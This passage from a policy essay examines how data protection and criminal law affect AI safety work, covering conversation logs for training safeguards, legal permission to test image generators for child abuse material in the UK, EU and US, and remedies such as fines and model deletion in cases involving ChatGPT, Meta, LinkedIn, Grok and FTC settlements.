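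Clio limits what staff see, but it still has to process the original conversations. It also discards small groups of conversations, so it can miss one person planning an attack, and a developer needs to combine it with a classifier that checks each conversation. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a similar system that uses differential privacy, which gives a stronger privacy guarantee but makes rare behaviour even harder to see.

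Training safeguards may require fewer real conversations than companies suggest. In early 2025, Anthropic reported on classifiers trained mostly on synthetic conversations, which language models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In an automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The attacks were also synthetic, so the test doesn't show that developers can do without real logs, which they still need to discover tricks that nobody on the safety team has thought of.

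Keeping logs also creates risks. Thieves could steal them, and courts can order a company to hand them over. In November 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to give the news publishers suing it for copyright infringement 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from users who had no part in the dispute.

### Images that are illegal to possess

Testing whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse images raises a more direct legal conflict, this time with criminal law rather than data minimization law. In the UK, making, possessing or distributing such images is a crime even if AI generated them. A tester who asks an image generator for one creates an illegal image only if the safeguard fails, so the testers most likely to face prosecution are those who find the faults that a developer needs to fix.

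In a memorandum to the UK Parliament, the British government argued that without testing, developers cannot tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix works. This reasoning is convincing, but it isn't evidence of how many images better testing would prevent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 figure and explains that offenders adapt ordinary AI models by training them on abuse images. Testing before release can't stop somebody from retraining an open-weight model afterwards, but it can show how easily the original produces such images.

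Developers can do some of this work without possessing anything illegal. To clean training data, they can compare digital fingerprints of images, called hashes, with lists of hashes of known abuse images. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method to find more than 3,000 suspected cases in LAION-5B, a public list of links to images for training AI. The organisation behind the dataset withdrew it, removed 2,236 links using lists from child protection organisations, and released the cleaned version in 2024. But hash lists cover only images that somebody has already identified, so they miss newly generated ones.

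Testers can check separately whether a finished model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, so a developer could remove one of the two abilities. This test doesn't show whether a filter would block the combination. Developers could also send a detection program to an organisation that lawfully holds abuse images and receive only the error rates back.

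### Permission to test in the UK, the EU and the US

The British government announced its solution in November 2025 in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The law would let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that these testers could examine models before release, and that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

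Hanson (2025) says in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence can also cover tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming children, and tests involving extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the detailed regulations need Parliament's approval and must include strict safeguards for testers.

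The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The act lets ministers permit testing but does not itself authorise any company. It is unclear whether ministers have made the necessary regulations, so a developer cannot assume it has permission.

The same act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* listed this offence as not yet in force. People who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence. A tester might be able to use it, but would have to prove it after being charged. Authorisation would let testers know beforehand that the law protects them.

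Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that, from 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material and general systems that foreseeably produce it because their developers have not put reasonable safeguards in place. To be adequate, safeguards must be shown to prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, which is hard to do without testing.

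The EU regulation allows testing only where national law provides a defence for people with a legitimate reason to handle abuse images. A developer could therefore have the same duty to prevent such images in two EU countries but permission to test in only one. The EU has left the criminal law to its member states, so developers who take the ban seriously will face this problem until those states act.

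US federal law has no general exception for testers either. It offers a defence to people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That helps someone who comes across an image by accident, but not a team that runs thousands of tests. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, has argued that Congress should protect good-faith testers from prosecution.

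In 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill that would give limited legal protection to developers who follow official guidance on screening their training data for abuse images. The bill deals mainly with datasets, so it would not clearly protect someone who tries to make a finished model generate such images. It is unclear whether Congress has advanced the bill.

### Which conflicts are real

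Authorising testers is the right way to resolve the conflict over illegal images. Weakening data minimization would not help, because a company with a valid legal ground under the GDPR would still be committing a crime.

Data minimization law also conflicts with using sensitive data for bias tests, but less than it did when Google wrote its submission, because European developers now have a legal route to use such data for all kinds of AI systems. It is still hard to get enough answers from small groups and let outsiders check the results without exposing the people concerned. Lawmakers could help by allowing an independent body to hold the sensitive data and run the tests for several companies.

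Most of the difficulty with user logs comes from caution or unclear rules. Bitkom (2024), a German industry association whose members include Google, calls for clear guidance on how the GDPR applies to AI. Google complains that the EDPB's case-by-case approach gives companies too little certainty. Both have a point about logs, since a developer cannot tell from the GDPR whether an authority would accept keeping them for two years. The EDPB could say what evidence would justify a given retention period. Guidance would not be enough for conversations about suicide and other health matters, because no exception clearly covers collecting them to train safeguards.

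Google's general claim that smaller datasets make models less safe still lacks evidence. A company that wants an exemption for safety should name the data, the safety task and the measured loss in safety without that data, and explain why synthetic data or a smaller sample would not be enough.

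## Choosing a remedy when a model was trained unlawfully

Suppose a data protection authority finds that a developer had no legal ground for training its chatbot on thousands of private phone numbers. The chatbot is already in use, and some of the numbers may be in its weights. Most of the remedies the authority can choose from would leave those weights unchanged.

### What each remedy can change

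According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, national authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. Where partial erasure is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. They may also consider whether the developer could remedy the violation in another way, such as by retraining the model.

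| Remedy | Effect on the existing model | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | None | Deterrence only |
| Notices and opt-outs | None | Less data, if people object |
| Halt to collecting or using the data | None once training is over | The data is missing |
| Deletion of the dataset | None | The data is missing unless the developer collects it again |
| Retraining without the data | A new model takes its place | They can build on the new model |
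| Deletion of the model | The developer can no longer use it | The developer has to start again |

An authority could also ask for an output filter, which hides the numbers, or for machine unlearning, which changes the weights but may leave the information recoverable. Most unlearning methods need the text the model is supposed to forget, so deleting the dataset first can make the model harder to repair.

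Authorities judging whether a measure is proportionate may consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule that forbids any use of data processed in breach of data protection law. Whether that rule covers a model depends on whether its weights still contain personal data.

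### Who uses the model next

The EDPB's opinion distinguishes three scenarios. In the first, the company that trained the model unlawfully also runs it, and personal data remains in the weights. An order to delete that data would also prevent the company from using it later. Without such an order, the authority must decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of running the model. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the earlier breach counts against it in the balancing test, partly because people may not expect their data to be used this way.

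In the second scenario, another company uses the model, such as a bank that licenses the chatbot to answer customers' questions. The bank must assess for itself whether the developer trained the model lawfully. It should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and the check should be more detailed if the bank's own use is riskier. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive. A published finding against a developer can therefore hurt its sales even if the authority orders nothing else, because companies that license the model can no longer say they didn't know about the infringement.

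In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the model passes the EDPB's anonymity test, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect later use.

Letting companies keep unlawfully trained models that reveal no personal data gives them an incentive to collect data unlawfully. A bank could collect the records of 100,000 borrowers without a legal ground, train a simple credit formula on them and delete the records. The formula reveals nothing about any borrower, so the bank may keep using it and keep whatever it gained from the unlawfully collected data.

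The EDPB sets two limits: a developer cannot merely assert that its model is anonymous, and authorities keep their powers over the original training. Those powers formally include ordering the deletion of the model, but an authority would struggle to show that deletion is proportionate when the model contains no personal data. The rule rewards developers for building models that don't leak personal data, though it mainly helps narrow models like the bank's.

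### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began an investigation. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists the nine conditions on which the authority then suspended its order. Most concerned notices, ways to object, age checks and a media campaign. OpenAI also had to stop using its contract with users as the legal ground for training and rely instead on either consent or legitimate interest. It chose legitimate interest and gave users a form to opt out. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled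 EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), the service was available again on 28 April 2023.

Only one of the nine conditions dealt with false statements by the model. It required OpenAI to let people have errors about themselves corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, have their data deleted. OpenAI answered that it was still researching correction, and offered an email address and its deletion form in the meantime. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

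In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal ground for training before training began.

Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, solely because the Garante lacked jurisdiction. The court had suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before February 2024, but the court found no legal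 basis for treating them differently.

In its commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, which the court did not examine. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ChatGPT before the judgment, so even a complete victory for the Garante would have come too late to affect the models it had investigated.

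*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, this was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations in 2023. The article also credits the Garante's brief ban with changing, within weeks, a product used by hundreds of millions of people, whereas the fine did not change the product.

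### Ireland, Meta AI and LinkedIn

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the important cases because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. The DPC prefers to act early, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence a product before the company starts using personal data.

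Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. Meta later returned with a revised plan to start on 27 May 2025. The DPC's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes, which include clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, filters on the training data and the outputs, and steps to remove identifying details.

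The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) stresses that the regulator has neither approved Meta's training nor found it compliant. Once Meta has completed a training run with European data, it has to report on how well its safeguards work.

LinkedIn's case comes closer to data minimization in the strict sense. The company announced in March 2025 that from November it would train its own models on members' data. After talks with the DPC, it reduced the kinds of data it would use and shortened the period they would come from. It also improved its measures for excluding data from users under 18 and added filters for potentially sensitive content, such as posts in trade union groups. The DPC has not approved this training either.

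In both cases the regulator intervened before training began, so its recommendations could affect what the models learned. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has published a comparison with models trained under the original plans.

### Ireland and Grok

The DPC intervened later with X, formerly Twitter, which had been training its AI model, Grok, on Europeans' public posts for months before it put all its safeguards in place. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court, using an urgent power for the first time as a lead authority. X agreed to stop training on the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (The Irish Times, 2024).

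X made the undertaking permanent in September, which ended the case. The Data Protection Commission (2024) welcomed the outcome but announced no order to retrain or delete a model. Its press release quotes the judge as saying in August that the data already seemed to be in use for training Grok. Stopping then limited further training but could not remove what a model had already learned.

The Data Protection Commission (2025) later began examining whether X had broken the law, opening a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025. It was still gathering information at the end of that year, and it is unclear whether it has since reached a decision. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a second inquiry in February 2026, but this one concerns sexualised images made with Grok rather than its training data.

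A new dispute arose in November 2026 over AI agents, which can read a user's email and messages. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, relaying a POLITICO report, says X had trained models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended the practice when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked it to.

On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) reported that several companies had planned to train on private messages accessed through AI agents but had committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR because the people who wrote to the user probably don't know that an agent is reading their messages. Several companies also promised not to train on special categories of data.

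If a company had only planned such training, the commitment keeps details like a friend's phone number in a private message out of the model. X had reportedly already trained on some of the material, so its models may still retain some of it despite the pause.

### Cologne and Brazil

Days before Meta's European training was due to start, the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May 2025. After a summary examination, it held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and had no equally effective alternative that was less intrusive. It took into account that users could object or make their posts private, and that Meta would remove some identifying details.

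The court also addressed the ban on using sensitive data. It reasoned that if a post contains sensitive data about someone other than its author, the ban applies only once that person asks for the data to be removed. The Court of Justice has taken a similar approach to search engines.

The organisation could not appeal the ruling, because the court gave it in urgent proceedings. A court could still decide differently after a full trial, but by then Meta would have a finished model. Refusing an urgent order therefore has a lasting effect on the model's weights, even though the ruling is provisional.

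Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, took the opposite approach to a similar plan. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais for noncompliance. Meta switched off some generative AI features in the country. On 30 August the authority lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form, open the form to people without an account, and exclude the data of users under 18 for the time being. The authority did not order Meta to retrain or delete any model. It is unclear whether the authority has issued a final decision.

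### The American deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than European authorities by requiring several companies to destroy algorithms along with the data used to build them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer give up its profits.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement imposed no fine but required the company to delete those photos, the facial data it had derived without consent, and any face recognition models developed with users' pictures. The company had already closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its newest face recognition model used no data from Ever's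 users. The order therefore seems to have deprived the company of an older model without putting it out of business.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that it collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The public documents do not show whether such algorithms existed or how deleting them affected the app.

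The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff once searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. In 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images collected for the system and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the system years earlier.

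In this last case, deletion was a safety measure as well as a privacy remedy, because the system itself was harming people. But all three models were narrow, and two of the companies had already stopped using theirs. The FTC is not known to have ordered any developer to delete a general-purpose language model.

X is also trying to end an American order. In 2022 the company, then Twitter, settled by paying $150 million and accepting long-term privacy duties. It had asked users for phone numbers to secure their accounts, then used the numbers for advertising. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that X says the order blocks its work on AI, and that the FTC opened the request to public comment in June 2026. It is unclear whether the agency has ruled on it. The order shows that duties about future data can burden a developer even when it does not have to delete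 a model.

### How often the model itself changed

| Case | Remedy | Company's response | Effect on a trained model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023–2026) | Temporary block, nine conditions, €15 million fine | New notices, objection forms, age checks | None known | Fine annulled; merits undecided |
| Ireland, Meta AI (2024–2025) | Pause and recommendations | Notices, objection form, filters | None; changes came before training | Training allowed to proceed, not approved |
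| Ireland, LinkedIn (2025) | Recommendations | Less data, more filters | None; changes came before training | Under monitoring, not approved |
| Ireland, X's Grok (2024) | Urgent court action | Stopped using certain posts | None known | No decision known in the 2025 inquiry |
| Ireland, AI agents (2026) | Requests to several companies | Promised not to train on private messages | None known | Talks continue |
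| Cologne, Meta (2025) | Court refused to stop training | Went ahead | None | Not open to appeal, but provisional |
| Brazil, Meta (2024) | Suspension with daily fines | Notices, objection form, no data from minors | None known | Suspension lifted |
| US, Everalbum (2021) | Deletion of data and models | Accepted; had a newer model | Deletion required | Settled |
| US, WW/Kurbo (2022) | $1.5 million, deletion of data and algorithms | Accepted | Deletion required; extent unknown | Settled |
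| US, Rite Aid (2023) | Five-year ban, deletion of data and algorithms | Accepted; had stopped use | Deletion required; extent unknown | Settled |

In four of these ten cases the company improved its notices or objection tools, and in five it limited the data for future training. Three companies had to delete models, all in the United States. No remedy in the table is known to have changed the weights of a finished general-purpose language model. The table covers prominent cases rather than a random sample, and companies may have made changes they never announced.

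This pattern arises partly because authorities need years to establish an infringement, while developers replace their models every few months. Regulators have also achieved the most when a company needed their goodwill before a launch, and at that stage there are no weights to correct.

Formal penalties have been weaker than the announced fines suggest. In Ireland, a court must confirm a fine before the state can collect it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that companies have paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines imposed by the Data Protection Commission, less than half of one per cent. Much of the rest may still be payable, but a fine is a poor deterrent if it is collected a decade later.

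### The case for deleting models

Supporters of deletion orders argue that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from algorithms built with it, a principle the former FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter set out in 2021. A company that is fined but allowed to keep the model can treat the fine as the price of the data.

The effect on deterrence can be estimated. Let V be the extra profit from using the data unlawfully, F the fine, and p the probability that an authority catches and punishes the company. Then:

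expected gain with a fine only = V − p × F

expected gain with a fine and deletion = (1 − p) × V − p × F

Suppose the data is worth €200 million to the company, the fine is €15 million and the chance of punishment is one half. If the penalty is only a fine, the company expects to gain €192.5 million. If the penalty also includes deletion, it still expects to gain €92.5 million. To remove the expected gain, the fine would have to be €400 million without deletion or €200 million with it.

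Deletion therefore helps a great deal when punishment is likely, but if the chance is one in ten, it lowers the necessary fine only from €2 billion to €1.8 billion. Even this overstates the benefit, because the calculation assumes that the order arrives before the company has earned anything from the model. Deletion orders have no cap, but the GDPR limits fines for the most serious breaches to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A small developer with a valuable model may therefore face no fine large enough to deter it.

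Deletion also protects people whose details remain in the weights. With only a fine, the owner of the phone number would still have to rely on a filter.

### The case against

Retraining a large language model is extremely expensive, and a deletion order imposes that cost however small the unlawful part of the data was. The law professor Tiffany Li warned in 2022 that destroying algorithms could harm small companies most. A start-up may have only one model, while a large developer may have a successor almost ready, as Everalbum did on a smaller scale.

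A second objection is that replacing a model could reduce safety. Developers spend months testing a model for dangerous abilities, teaching it to refuse harmful requests and adjusting their monitoring to its particular weaknesses. They would have to repeat much of this for the replacement, and they would be tempted to skip some of it if the deadline were tight. Users might also move to a less careful competitor in the meantime.

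This objection is plausible, but nobody has measured the loss. The developer would still have its safety data, tests and experience, so it would lose mainly time, which an authority can allow for when it sets the deadline. The objection does not apply to a company like Rite Aid, whose system was already unsafe.

Copies are a harder problem. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may hold them, and an order against the developer does not delete their copies. The developer often doesn't know who they are, so it cannot tell them about the erasure. Other companies may also have trained models on the original model's answers. For open-weight models, an authority can achieve far more by delaying the release than by ordering deletion afterwards.

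Deletion is also irreversible, and courts sometimes overturn decisions. If the Garante had ordered OpenAI in November 2024 to destroy GPT-4, the company might have had to comply sixteen months before the Rome court held that the authority had no jurisdiction. Courts are likely to suspend such orders during an appeal. In November 2025, the Irish High Court suspended an order against TikTok over data transfers to China, after the company argued that complying would require irreversible and very costly steps. The DPC has appealed the suspension.

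### A remedy in stages

An authority can avoid most of these difficulties by having the model taken out of use before it is destroyed. It could immediately forbid further training on the unlawful data and require filters that block the personal details at risk of exposure. The developer would then have to leave the data out of its next model and withdraw the old one by a fixed date. A sealed copy, which the developer could not use commercially, would preserve the evidence and let the developer restore the model if a court annulled the decision.

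Ireland's DPC has already set a deadline of this kind. In June 2025 it gave the Department of Social Protection nine months to stop using facial data for its identity cards unless the department could find a valid legal ground. The department has appealed, but the order shows how a regulator can allow time to change a large system without letting the unlawful use continue indefinitely.

For the chatbot with the phone numbers, withdrawal in stages would probably be enough, together with a fine large enough to cancel the profit. Immediate deletion makes more sense for a narrow model that the company built almost entirely from unlawful data, a system that is itself harming people, or a developer that broke the law deliberately. Those cases involve little lawful work to save, and a model like the bank's credit formula costs almost nothing to retrain.
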